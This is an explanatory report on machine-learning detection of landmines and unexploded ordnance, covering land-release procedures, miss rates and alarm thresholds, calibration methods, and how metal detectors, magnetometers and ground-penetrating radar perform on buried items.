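# Machine Learning for Landmine and Unexploded Ordnance Detection: Managing the Risk of Missed Items

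## How mined land is searched, and what a missed item means

Humanitarian demining finds and removes the landmines and other munitions left behind by war, so that people can farm, build and walk on the land again. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that at least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination by anti-personnel mines. Deminers still do most of the searching with hand-held metal detectors, and some of it with dogs, rats, heavy machines, ground-penetrating radar and drone-mounted cameras. Machine learning, meaning software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, helps interpret the readings. A model trained on past readings sorts new ones into probable munitions and probable junk. A false alarm leads to a needless excavation, often of a nail or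 a shell splinter, while a miss leaves a live item in ground that the authorities may then hand back as safe.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes Landmine Monitor, the standard annual count of victims. The 2025 edition recorded at least 6,279 people killed or injured in 2024. The 2026 edition, published on 24 November, recorded at least 6,929 in 2025, 10% more and the highest total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that 1,955 of them died and 4,930 were injured; the other 44 are presumably people whose fate nobody recorded. Civilians made up 84% of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of the civilians whose age was known.

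Two countries account for about half of the total. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria. Myanmar's count fell from 2,029 the year before. Syria's rose by 587, which is most of the worldwide increase of 650, if the Monitor has not since revised its 2024 figures. Syrians have returned home in large numbers since the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, often to uncleared land, while in Myanmar both sides of a civil war are still using mines. The totals therefore reflect contamination and exposure, and are a poor guide to how often deminers miss items.

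### What lies in the ground

Demining organisations use "explosive ordnance" as the umbrella term for mines, unexploded ordnance (munitions that were fired, dropped or thrown but failed to go off), abandoned munitions and improvised explosive devices. The *Glossary of mine action terms, definitions and abbreviations* (2003), one of the International Mine Action Standards maintained by the UN Mine Action Service (UNMAS), defines mines by what sets them off. A person sets off an anti-personnel mine by presence, proximity or contact, while a vehicle sets off an anti-vehicle mine. A home-made device with either kind of trigger also counts as a mine.

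How a mine is built matters more to a searcher than its legal category. Anti-personnel mines usually sit at or just under the surface, because a footstep has to set them off, and many models fit in one hand. Many have plastic cases and little metal beyond a few parts of the fuze. Anti-vehicle mines are much larger, hold far more explosive and often lie a little deeper, and some are also nearly all plastic. Scatterable mines are delivered by aircraft, rockets or artillery and land on the surface. The most relevant to this report is the PFM-1, a small plastic anti-personnel mine that is the usual target in research with drone imagery. Grass, leaves and silt can cover it within a season or two.

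Cluster munitions open in the air and release explosive submunitions, each weighing less than 20 kilograms under the treaty definition. Those that fail to explode lie on or near the surface, often scattered across a wide area. MAG (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, an increase of nearly 240% in a year. Unexploded shells and aircraft bombs are big pieces of steel and in principle easy to detect, but they hit the ground fast, and a heavy bomb can end up buried metres deep.

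A metal detector responds to metal whether or not explosive is present, so signal strength is a poor guide to danger. A nail near the surface can give a louder tone than a plastic mine beneath it. Rabie and Basto (2026), in *Land Release Research Agenda*, a review for the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), describe how low metal content, depth and soil combine to limit these instruments. Mineral-rich soil produces its own signals, which can hide weak targets and cause false alarms. Floods and shifting sand can leave items deeper than they were laid. In some countries the required clearance depth is greater than the depth at which detectors work reliably, so an operator can follow the detector's instructions exactly and still have no good grounds for calling the lowest layer clear.

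The task order also has to state a target size and a search depth, because nobody can check an instruction to "find everything." GICHD's *Technical Note 07.11/03* (2021) advises countries to set a minimum depth and a minimum target size in their national standards. Afghanistan's rules for clearing battlefields that contain no mines, in *Annex A to Article 4 extension request AMAS 06.02 Battle Area Clearance* (2024), let planners set the depth for each area according to the hazard and the intended use of the land. A pasture can therefore be searched to a shallower depth than a building plot, but that depth may be too shallow if someone later builds on the pasture.

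### From suspicion to release

Deminers do other work before they walk into a field with a detector. The whole process of returning a field to use is called land release, and UNMAS's *Land Release* (2009, amended 2019) divides it into three kinds of activity.

In a non-technical survey, the team stays out of the hazardous area and collects military records, accident reports and accounts from residents and former combatants. The area is entered in the database as a suspected hazardous area if the evidence is indirect, such as good farmland that no one is using or a villager's report. It is entered as a confirmed hazardous area if there is direct evidence, such as visible mine parts, craters, an animal that set off a device, or an accident at a known spot. Fear alone does not count as evidence, even though it may keep people off the land for years.

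In a technical survey, teams enter the area with detectors, dogs or machines to establish where the contamination starts and stops, which they can do without locating every item. In clearance, the team removes or destroys all explosive ordnance in a specified area down to a specified depth. The three activities usually follow in this order, but UNMAS does not require it, and a team with strong evidence can go straight to clearance. Clearance also produces evidence, because the pattern of mines already found helps the team work out where the minefield ends.

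Each activity has its own way of releasing land:

- Cancelled land was on the books as hazardous until non-technical survey concluded that there was no evidence of contamination.
- Reduced land went through technical survey, with the same conclusion.
- Cleared land is land from which a team has removed or destroyed all the specified hazards, to the specified depth.

Most land is released without clearance. Landmine Monitor found that countries in the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,114.82 square kilometres in 2024, 80% of it through non-technical survey. The share was higher for areas with cluster munitions in Ukraine. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* lists 98.39 square kilometres released there by non-technical survey in 2025, 10.96 by technical survey and 4.19 by clearance, although the clearance figure comes from the operators and the other two from a central database.

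UNMAS asks for the same level of confidence whichever route is used to release the land. This matters because an item can be missed long before anyone switches on a detector. If a survey team draws a boundary too tightly, mines outside it stay in the ground and nobody searches for them. Rabie and Basto point out that non-technical survey relies mostly on what local people remember, and that this knowledge fades as they move away.

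Different people make the decisions at each stage. The national mine action authority, the state body that regulates the work, accredits the organisations that survey and clear, agrees the criteria for suspected and confirmed areas, and determines how much effort is enough. Such an authority plans and assesses operations using a rulebook like South Sudan's *National Technical Standard & Guidelines* (2025). During survey, the demining organisation gathers the evidence and proposes boundaries within the authority's criteria. Before clearance, the authority, or whoever issues the task on its behalf, fixes the area and depth to be cleared. In the lane, a deminer who hears a tone decides whether to investigate it or move on. The authority accepts the land after quality checks. UNMAS also wants landowners and land users to be involved in setting the release criteria, since people will not use a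 field they do not trust.

An area where a search found nothing can be released if the search could reasonably have been expected to find contamination had there been any. The more sensitive the search, the more reassuring it is to find nothing, and that sensitivity can be measured.

### Four outcomes of a detection decision

Suppose a team searches all of a one-hectare field (10,000 square metres) that holds 20 mines and 2,500 harmless pieces of metal. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the rate of 100 false alarms for each mine found, which is the upper end of the range that Rabie and Basto give for metal detectors.

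| | Mine | Harmless object |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 19 (hits) | 1,900 (false alarms) |
| Not reported | 1 (miss) | 600 (correct rejections) |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Detection probability, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real items that the search reports: 19 of 20, or 95%.
- The miss rate is the remainder: 1 of 20, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of reports that turn out to be real items: 19 of 1,919, or about 1%.
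- False alarms per unit area come to 1,900 over 10,000 square metres, or 0.19 per square metre.

The last measure divides false alarms by area. Researchers in many disciplines would divide them by the number of harmless cases, but ground has no natural unit to count as a case. The table uses pieces of scrap as the cases. In a real field, nobody knows how many pieces there are, and bare soil can also set off a detector, so area is the practical denominator. It also gives the number of holes per square metre that a team should expect to dig.

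Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless here. A detector that never sounded an alarm would be 99.2% accurate, because it would be right about all 2,500 harmless objects and wrong only about the 20 mines. The detector in the table finds mines, but its accuracy is about 25%.

Precision is also flawed because it depends on the field as much as on the detector. If the same detector is used on a hectare with the same scrap but only two mines, its precision drops to about 0.1%. Detection probability does not depend on the number of mines, but it does vary with the type of mine, the depth and the soil, so a single figure for a detector means little unless those conditions are stated.

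A small miss rate can still leave many mines in the ground. Teams around the world cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). If those mines had been 95% of what was there, about 6,000 would remain, and if they had been 99.5%, about 580 would remain. These percentages illustrate scale and are not estimates of how well the teams did.

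### Why a miss is hard to reverse

Deminers discover a false alarm when they dig and find something harmless, such as a bottle cap. They lose a few minutes and some patience, then carry on. Digging also shows which alarms were real, so an ordinary clearance log contains everything needed to calculate precision.

Clearance teams cannot fill in the bottom row of the table during a search, because nobody digs where the detector reports nothing, so a miss looks the same as a correct rejection. A clearance log alone therefore cannot give the detection probability, however long it runs. To measure that, someone has to know independently where the mines are, for example by planting inert ones. For the same reason, retraining a model on excavation results corrects it for false alarms but not for the mines it missed, unless somebody also digs in places where it reported nothing.

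When the land is then handed over, the team takes down the warning signs and marking tape and moves to the next task. People who had avoided the field for years come back to plough it, graze animals on it or dig foundations. Avoiding the field had given them some protection, so a missed mine is more dangerous after the handover than before it, at least in places where people had actually stayed away.

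Inspectors may check part of the land again after clearance, though UNMAS accepts that a formal inspection is not always justified. UNMAS also asks for longer-term monitoring of all released land, whether cancelled, reduced or cleared. This monitoring records incidents, accidents and missed items as they come to light, but does not involve searching the land again with detectors. The first evidence of a missed item may be an explosion, or a mine that a farmer turns up with a hoe. The authority can then investigate, reopen the area and send a team back, which is much easier with good records, but this comes too late to help the person who found the mine.

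Residual risk is the danger that remains after land is released, and missed items are only one part of it. Another part is items below the specified depth, which the task never covered. Land can also be released as free of mines while other munitions are still suspected, in which case UNMAS calls for further measures before anyone treats it as free of all hazards. These distinctions make no difference to someone farming the land, but they matter a good deal when judging whether a detector failed.

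The time spent digging limits how many false alarms a team should accept to avoid one miss. At an assumed 15 minutes per hole, the 1,900 false alarms in the invented hectare would take 475 hours to dig. The next field has to wait that long, and families who need it for food or firewood may walk into it anyway.

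## Setting the alarm threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

A machine-learning detector gives each buried object, or each patch of ground, a score. Someone must then choose the alarm threshold, the score above which a team digs. A lower threshold detects more explosive items but also produces more false alarms, so the right setting depends on how serious the consequences of a missed item are compared with those of a false alarm.

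### The expected-cost rule

Suppose an object has probability p of being explosive. Digging it up costs c, whatever turns out to be in the hole. Leaving it costs nothing if it is scrap and L if it is a mine, so the average cost of leaving it is p × L. Digging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

If a dig costs $100 and a miss costs $1 million, both purely illustrative figures, the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 probability that an object is a mine. For objects right at that threshold, a team would dig 10,000 on average to recover one mine, and those digs would cost $1 million, the same as one miss.

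Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities. The usual textbook threshold, which the review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) also uses, is c/(c + L). It differs from the earlier threshold because it counts the cost of a dig only when the alarm is false, whereas a demining team bears that cost for every dig. With these figures the two thresholds are almost identical.

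L is the average loss per missed item, so it has to include the chance that someone sets the item off. If one missed mine in ten injures somebody, and a casualty counts as $1 million, L is $100,000. The threshold changes in proportion. The last column of the table uses the hypothetical hectare from the previous section, where the team left about 600 objects in the ground. It shows how many mines to expect among those objects if each had a probability of being a mine just under the threshold.

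| Loss from a miss (L) | Threshold, with c = $100 | Expected mines among 600 objects left |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.006 |

*Removable Defects* (2026) applies the same reasoning to automated systems that must either act or escalate a task, and calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant." In demining, L also varies by location. A mine under a footpath is more likely to hurt someone than one in open grazing land, so a single threshold for a whole district would be too lax for the footpath or too strict for the grazing land.

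That hectare held 20 mines and 2,500 harmless objects, so an object picked at random has about a 0.8% probability of being a mine, roughly 80 times the threshold. Without a detector, the team should dig up every object. With one, the team can leave an object in the ground only if scrap is at least about 80 times as likely as a mine to produce its reading. If the hectare held only two mines, a factor of eight would be enough.

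### Probabilities close to zero

All of this assumes that p is right. Perello Nieto points out in *Introduction to Optimal Decision Making* that optimal decisions require the true probabilities, but in practice we have to use estimates. Suppose a model outputs 1 in 10,000 for objects whose real probability is 1 in 1,000. The error is less than a tenth of a percentage point and would barely change a measure of average accuracy. But the expected loss from leaving each of those objects is $1,000, while digging it up costs $100.

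Checking such a figure is expensive. A team would have to dig up objects that the detector gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a mine, and count the mines. If it dug up 10,000 of them and found no mines, the true rate could still be three times the threshold, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 digs without a mine, at a cost of $3 million. Routine clearance will not supply this data, because the detector is supposed to make those digs unnecessary.

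Some researchers try to estimate how uncertain a model is about its classifications. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, ran an image classifier repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and took disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. They tested the method on simulated data and present it as a proof of concept. It may help flag unfamiliar images, but it does not make a score accurate to one part in 10,000.

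During training, the developer can also penalise the model more for an error on a mine than for an error on scrap, which is called cost-weighted training. Elkan proves a related result on how to change the share of negative examples in the training data so that a standard learning method makes cost-optimal decisions. In theory, cost-weighted training is equivalent to moving the threshold. If errors on mines count 10,000 times as much as errors on scrap, the model's output reaches 50% when the true probability of a mine is about 1 in 10,000.

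In practice, weighting differs from moving the threshold because it changes what the model learns, which can help when mines are so rare that an unweighted model almost ignores them. Weighting also inflates the model's outputs, so they are no longer probabilities, and applying the threshold c/L to them counts the loss from a miss twice. With weighting, changing L requires retraining the model, whereas moving a threshold takes seconds. Neither technique guarantees a particular miss rate.

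### The ROC curve and rare targets

A detector with badly calibrated scores can still be useful if mines mostly score higher than scrap. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well the scores separate the two. Each point on the curve shows the detection probability (vertical axis) and false alarms (horizontal axis) at one threshold. For mine detectors, false alarms are often counted per square metre. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right.

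*A fully convolutional neural network to classify UXOs* (2026) reports a test in which a network used electromagnetic readings to classify 35 buried objects, 17 of them munitions and 18 clutter. At the threshold where a team would dig up all 17 munitions, it would also dig up five pieces of clutter. An older, physics-based method did equally well. The researchers could find that threshold because they knew what was buried, but a team in a live field has to choose one without that knowledge.

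Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores above a randomly chosen piece of background. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. When targets are rare, this area can make a detector look much better than it is. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on drone images with 272 narrow bands of colour. In the largest scene, the matched filter, a standard method, had an area of 0.994 but an average precision (precision averaged across all levels of detection) of 0.043.

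The gap arises mostly because mine pixels are so rare. The scene has about 5.9 million pixels, and only 248 of them belong to the PFM-1 mines. A detector that flagged every mine pixel and 0.1% of the background would flag about 5,900 wrong pixels, for a precision of 4%. When Lekhak and colleagues cropped the scene to a region about one-eleventh the size, the matched filter's average precision rose to 0.523, while the area under its curve stayed at 0.994. Part of the improvement came from cropping out survey markers that had caused false alarms. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0.994 could not tell how many needless excavations to expect.

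### Capping the miss rate

A national authority may not want to assign a value to L. It can instead set a maximum miss rate and choose the threshold that gives the fewest false alarms within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach. If the maximum miss rate is 0.4%, for example, the authority would choose the leftmost point on the ROC curve with at least 99.6% detection.

*Landmine Detection Using Autoencoders on Multi-polarization GPR Volumetric Data* (2018) cites 99.6% as the United Nations' detection goal. It also cites a US Army allowance of one false alarm per 1.25 square metres, or 8,000 per hectare, and reports that no existing system met these criteria. Fixing both the detection rate and the false alarm rate can set a target that no detector meets at any threshold. The Neyman–Pearson approach fixes only the miss rate and accepts the resulting false alarms, which can be numerous.

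*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) adds a third outcome, "undecided", which can reduce errors among the cases that are classified. In a minefield, the team would still have to dig up the undecided objects or check them with another instrument.

If a developer picks the threshold at which exactly 5% of a sample of test mines go unreported, the true miss rate will be above 5% about half the time, through chance alone. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, warn that ordinary tuning does not keep the error under its limit with high probability. They instead set the threshold a little lower, by an amount that depends on the number of test mines.

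A cap on the miss rate and the c/L rule give different results in sparse fields. If the hectare held two mines, the team would leave more objects in the ground under the c/L rule, because each would be less likely to be a mine. Under a 5% cap, it would still dig up about 1,900 pieces of scrap to recover at most two mines. In densely mined ground, the same percentage cap allows more mines to be left behind. Trevelyan (2000), in *Quality Standards for Demining*, criticised the 99.6% standard for its weak foundations and proposed limiting the number of devices left per unit area. For Afghanistan, he put the acceptable level between one per hectare and one per ten hectares. However, he derived this range by assuming that existing clearance removed 99% of devices and that the result was already acceptable, so it mostly restates the practice of the time.

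A cap also puts a price on a miss. In the invented hectare, a team that stops at 95% detection leaves 601 objects in the ground, one of which is a mine. Digging them all up would recover the mine for $60,100, so by stopping, the team implicitly treats the miss as costing less than that.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a more recent way to enforce a cap. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, designed it to work with any model, good or bad. Applied to mines, it would go as follows:

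1. Set aside n known mines that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. For each possible threshold, count how many of them score too low to raise an alarm.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target miss rate.

With 199 calibration mines and a target miss rate of 5%, up to nine of the mines may score below the threshold. Counting the next, unseen mine as a miss makes that 10 in 200, or 5%. If that mine comes from the same source as the 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 200. The scores do not need to be accurate probabilities. A poor model still meets the target, but it produces many more false alarms.

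Strict miss-rate targets require many known mines. A 0.4% target requires at least 249, even if the model catches every one. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026), a study of screening for dangerous DNA orders, makes the same calculation for a 0.1% target and gets 999 known hazards.

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compares fixed and calibrated thresholds for camera-based detectors. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. With a threshold calibrated separately for each, both met miss-rate targets of 10%, 5% and 1% on average. False alarms occurred on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images at the 5% target and on 6.7% to 21.9% at the 1% target. Some fires produced no detection at all, and no usable threshold can recover those, just as none would recover a mine that leaves no trace in the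 sensor data.

The guarantee also holds only on average. At the 5% target, Sandireddy's detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke alone, but lower miss rates on easier images offset this. A detector calibrated on a mix of steel shells and plastic mines could likewise meet its overall target while missing too many of the plastic mines. Separate thresholds for each type would help, but each type would need its own calibration set.

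The most serious limitation for demining is that the new mine has to come from the same source as the calibration mines. A different soil, mine type or sensor breaks that assumption. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) measured the effect in medical scans, using a related method with a stronger guarantee. They set a threshold for each of 12 organs so that software would miss no more than 10% of the organ on average. On scans from a second source, the missed share exceeded that limit for seven of the organs, and for the duodenum it rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Two other organs stayed within the limit only because their threshold was zero, so the software marked everything, which in demining would mean digging up the whole field.

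Mathematical corrections for changes in the data are of limited use here. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the calibration data when the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. New soil can change that relation, because the same reading may mean something different there. They also prove a bound for arbitrary changes, which adds a penalty for the difference between old and new data. In Hasan's study, this penalty raised a 5% target to a guaranteed limit of 24% to 49%, even though the screener missed nothing in the tests.

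The remaining option is to recalibrate the threshold locally. Adhikary and colleagues needed 25 labelled scans from the new source to get usable thresholds for six organs, and the other six needed more scans or never reached a usable threshold. To do the same, a demining team would need known mines in the new ground, either planted or found by fully clearing part of the site.

### Should misses be avoided at any price?

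If a team had to avoid misses no matter how many false alarms resulted, L would be infinite and the threshold would be zero. The team would dig up every object and then all the soil in between. No one works this way, but a milder form of the idea is common and has drawbacks.

GICHD's *A Study of Manual Mine Clearance* (2005) describes a Cambodian site where 35 deminers had spent six months clearing 40% of the area. They had found 30 mines, all in one line, and no other contamination. Finishing would take an estimated nine more months, although the visiting researchers thought further mines very unlikely. The deminers could have spent those nine months clearing mined ground elsewhere.

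Suppose two fields contain 100 items each, and a budget can pay either for a method that finds 99% of items in both fields or for one that finds 99.9% in only one field. On average, the first method leaves one item per field, or two in total. The second leaves an average of 0.1 items in the field it covers and all 100 in the other, or 100.1 in total. Measured by the number of items left behind, the less thorough method is better.

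But people avoid a marked field and enter a released one. Robert Keeley, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, argues in *Counter-IED Report* (2026) that "rough and ready" clearance, such as removing only 80% of the items, therefore increases risk. In the example, the two methods lead to the same number of accidents if people use the marked field about 2% as much as a released one, and the thorough method is safer if they use it less than that.

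GICHD's study models 40 years of clearance in one Cambodian province. It compares machines that clear 95% of mines with manual teams that clear 99.6%, and the machines cover three times as much ground each year. The model gives 5,114 casualties with the machines, 10,850 with the manual teams and 14,025 with no clearance. GICHD adds that any faster method would have a clear advantage if it removed more than 80% of the mines. However, the model assumes that people do nothing to avoid mined areas, which favours the faster method, so the choice between speed and thoroughness depends mainly on how much people really use mined land.

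I would not carry that claim over to places where people do stay away.

Suppose three fields contain 100 items each, and a fast method covers all three while a method that finds 99.6% of items covers one and leaves the other two marked but uncleared. If the fast method finds 95% of items, it is safer only if people use marked fields more than about 7% as much as released ones. If it finds 80%, the figure is about 30%.

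The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Trevelyan reports that Cambodian civilians routinely used many mined areas in the dry season, when the hard ground made mines less likely to go off, and kept children and animals away in the wet season. He also notes that populations grow quickly once land is cleared, which increases the harm that anything left behind could do. The faster method therefore looks better where people already farm mined land out of need, and worse where they can manage without it. Avoiding mined land also means lost harvests and longer journeys.

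A second, different search can ease the trade-off. *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, a Norwegian defence research report, argues that even 99.6% is too low in realistic situations and proposes using several moderately effective methods in succession. Three independent methods that each find 90% of mines would together find 99.9%, for the sum of their costs. But the methods may not be independent, because a small plastic mine buried deep is hard for most instruments to find.

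### Putting a price on a life

The c/L rule needs a value for a casualty, and many people object to naming one. The main argument for naming it is that every limited budget implies a value anyway, and a value left unstated can be very low. Earlier studies of mine clearance mostly counted only a victim's lost income, which in Cambodia comes to about $2,000 over a lifetime. Cameron, Gibson and colleagues (2010), in *The value of statistical life and cost–benefit evaluations of landmine clearance*, note that many such evaluations made clearance look "socially wasteful."

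They instead asked people in rural Cambodia how they would trade money against the risk of dying in a landmine accident. The answers implied a value of $400,000 per statistical life, as if 10,000 people would each give up $40 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If every missed mine killed one person and a dig cost $100, the threshold would be 1 in 20 with a life valued by lost income and 1 in 4,000 with a life valued by the survey.

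One objection is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so the same survey in a richer country would probably give a higher figure and a stricter threshold for the same mine. Another is that those who save money on digging rarely walk on the land later. GICHD's study addresses this second objection with a principle from safety regulation that gives every individual an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, whatever the average benefit.

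Keeley proposes such a limit, a risk of one in a million per year, which he says is widely accepted in other industries. The c/L rule can allow a risk far above it. With L at $1 million, the 600 objects left in the invented hectare could include up to 0.06 mines on average. If a missed mine had a 1% chance each year of injuring the farmer who works there, their yearly risk would be as high as 600 in a million. Meeting the limit would mean leaving at most one mine per 10,000 such hectares.

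Keeley still takes cost into account. He pairs the limit with a duty to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", and he accepts that mine clearance competes for money with things like ambulances and kidney machines. An authority could combine the two approaches by setting a maximum risk for any one person and using c/L to decide how much further to reduce it.

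## Finding buried mines with metal detectors and ground-penetrating radar

Choosing a threshold helps only if mines and harmless ground produce different readings. Whether they do depends on the instrument, the item and the soil. Searchers use three main kinds of instrument to find buried items. Induction detectors respond to any metal, while magnetometers respond to iron and steel. Ground-penetrating radar responds to any object whose electrical properties differ from the surrounding soil's, so it can detect plastic.

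### What each instrument measures

An ordinary metal detector works by electromagnetic induction. A current in a coil creates a changing magnetic field, which drives small circulating currents in any metal it reaches. Those currents create a second magnetic field, which the detector picks up. Some detectors transmit continuously at one or more frequencies, while others send a pulse and measure how the response dies away. *Viability of Substituting Handheld Metal Detectors with an Airborne Metal Detection System* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and Brinkley, 2024) describes a pulsed instrument, the EM61Lite, designed to hang beneath a drone. It sends 150 pulses a second and measures the response at four times between 256 and 1,306 microseconds. The response from a small, shallow piece of metal fades early, while the response from a large object lasts into the final measurement.

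Currents in soil fade faster than currents in metal, so waiting briefly before measuring removes most of the soil's response. This works less well in soils rich in iron oxides, because some of their grains lose their magnetisation slowly and produce a signal that can overlap with the one from metal. An operator can lower the sensitivity until the detector stops responding to the ground, but it will then also miss the faintest targets, including plastic mines with very little metal.

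A magnetometer is a passive sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which iron and steel distort. It can detect a large steel shell at depths where a hand-held induction detector gets no response, but it does not detect other materials. SPH Engineering, which flew magnetometers by drone over a test field in Oklahoma, notes that plastic, aluminium and copper objects do not appear in the data. Volcanic rock and iron-bearing soil also distort the field.

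Ground-penetrating radar sends a short pulse of radio waves into the soil and records the echoes. An echo arises wherever the wave passes between materials with different permittivity, a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field. The wave travels at 30/√ε centimetres per nanosecond, where ε is the permittivity relative to a vacuum. At a flat boundary between materials 1 and 2, the reflected share of the wave's amplitude is

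(√ε₁ − √ε₂) / (√ε₁ + √ε₂).

*Landmine Detection Using Autoencoders on Multi-polarization GPR Volumetric Data* reports a permittivity of 4.5 for dry sand and 9 for damp sand in two test pits. Plastic and explosive have a permittivity of roughly 3, so a plastic mine would reflect about 10% of the radar wave's amplitude in the dry sand and 27% in the damp sand. In extremely dry sand, the reflection could almost vanish. However, water also makes soil absorb more of the wave on the way down and back, especially in clay, and this loss often outweighs the stronger reflection. Rain also complicates detection because the boundary between a dry top layer and wetter soil below produces an echo too.

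The strongest radar echo usually comes from the ground surface. In dry sand, the echo from a mine 5 centimetres down arrives only about 0.7 nanoseconds later. On smooth ground, software can predict the surface echo and remove it. On ploughed or stony ground, the surface echo changes shape and timing as the radar moves, and any part the software fails to remove can hide the echo from a shallow mine.

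Raising the sensor makes buried objects harder to detect with all three instruments. The magnetic distortion from a small object weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. An induction detector's field weakens on the way to the object, and the object's field weakens on the way back, so doubling the distance can make the signal 64 times weaker when the distance is large compared with the coil. Raising a radar antenna spreads the pulse over more ground and brings in more echoes from the surface. Kryvova, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *Field testing and evaluation*, a set of conference presentations on detector trials, recommend flying at 1 metre or lower to find buried items. Tall grass and shrubs make this impossible in many fields.

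### Items that leave no trace

If the readings over a certain kind of mine have exactly the same distribution as the readings over empty ground, any rule for raising alarms will flag both equally often. To flag 90% of those mines, it would have to flag 90% of the empty ground. More training data would not help, because the readings contain nothing that distinguishes the two. For the same reason, the search would not change the probability that such a mine is present.

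Kryvova and colleagues describe APEX, an advanced induction detector that matches each reading to a library of known munitions. In trials at five sites in Ukraine, it reliably detected metal items as small as a 23-millimetre projectile. It cannot detect mines with minimal metal, such as the PFM-1, and a larger library would not change that.

Lekhak and colleagues found that adjusting each line of EM61Lite data to a common baseline, before combining the lines into a map, revealed anomalies that the unadjusted map did not show. So when an analyst sees nothing in the data, a weak signal may still be there, and better software may find it.

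Knowing in advance which mines are detectable would help. *Modeling Buried Object Brightness and Visibility for Ground Penetrating Radar* (2021) estimates the probability that a radar observation contains a visible object, and proposes using this estimate to analyse failures and clean datasets. Removing mines with no echo makes sense for training data, because a model trained on them learns to associate mines with ordinary soil, but removing them from test data would hide misses. If 10 of 100 mines leave no echo and a developer removes them from the test, a detector that finds the other 90 scores 100% instead of 90%.

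### The Oklahoma comparison

In *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), Jasper Baur and colleagues compared nine kinds of sensor using 34 datasets from a seeded minefield, a test site where researchers had placed inert munitions at recorded positions. The sensors were colour, thermal, multispectral and hyperspectral cameras, laser scanning (lidar), synthetic aperture radar, induction sensors, magnetometers and ground-penetrating radar. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from many points along a flight path into a sharper image.

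*An Accessible Seeded Field for Humanitarian Mine Action Research* (Baur, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a site with 143 items laid out in a grid, at depths from the surface to 20 centimetres. Most are mines, grenades, shells, submunitions and improvised devices. The rest include scrap, such as drink cans and mobile phones, and empty holes that the team dug and refilled to check whether a sensor was responding to disturbed soil. Five nearly identical grenades sit at depths of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 centimetres, so that researchers can see how quickly a signal fades with depth.

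The comparison grades detections on a three-level index, which Baur and Nitsche introduced in *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation* (2025):

1. An anomaly is a signal at the target's location that differs from the local background.
2. An identifiable anomaly also has a shape, size or other feature characteristic of the item.
3. A unique identifiable anomaly is also hard to confuse with anything harmless.

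A metal detector's beep indicates only an anomaly. A PMN-1 mine seen from above may be identifiable, but it rarely counts as unique because it looks so much like a hockey puck. A mortar bomb is distinctive even in a fairly coarse image.

| Sensor | Targets | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-held induction and magnetometry | Buried, ferrous | Over 95% |
| Hand-held induction and magnetometry | Buried, plastic | Under 10% |
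| Radar on a cart | Buried, plastic | 55.6% |
| Radar on a drone | Buried, plastic | 18.2% |
| Colour camera on a drone | On the surface | 94.8% |

The index also helps compare false positives. Baur and Nitsche expect the most among plain anomalies, fewer among identifiable ones and the fewest among unique ones. Colour cameras did best by this measure, with 45.4% of targets uniquely identifiable. Kryvova and colleagues, whose presentations include one by Baur on the same work, report that radar, induction and magnetometry produced only anomalies. The instruments that can find buried items therefore produced the most ambiguous signals. Some induction detectors can, however, sort metal objects by their response, as the next section explains. The index ranks sensors by how ambiguous their signals are and does not count false alarms per square metre.

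No sensor worked for everything. One steel projectile showed up in 39 of the datasets' 42 surveys, while plastic mines in the same ground often left no visible anomaly. Lidar and synthetic aperture radar did not reliably detect any items. Baur concludes in the doctoral dissertation *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection* (2025) that the hand-held induction detector was the most effective instrument for buried targets.

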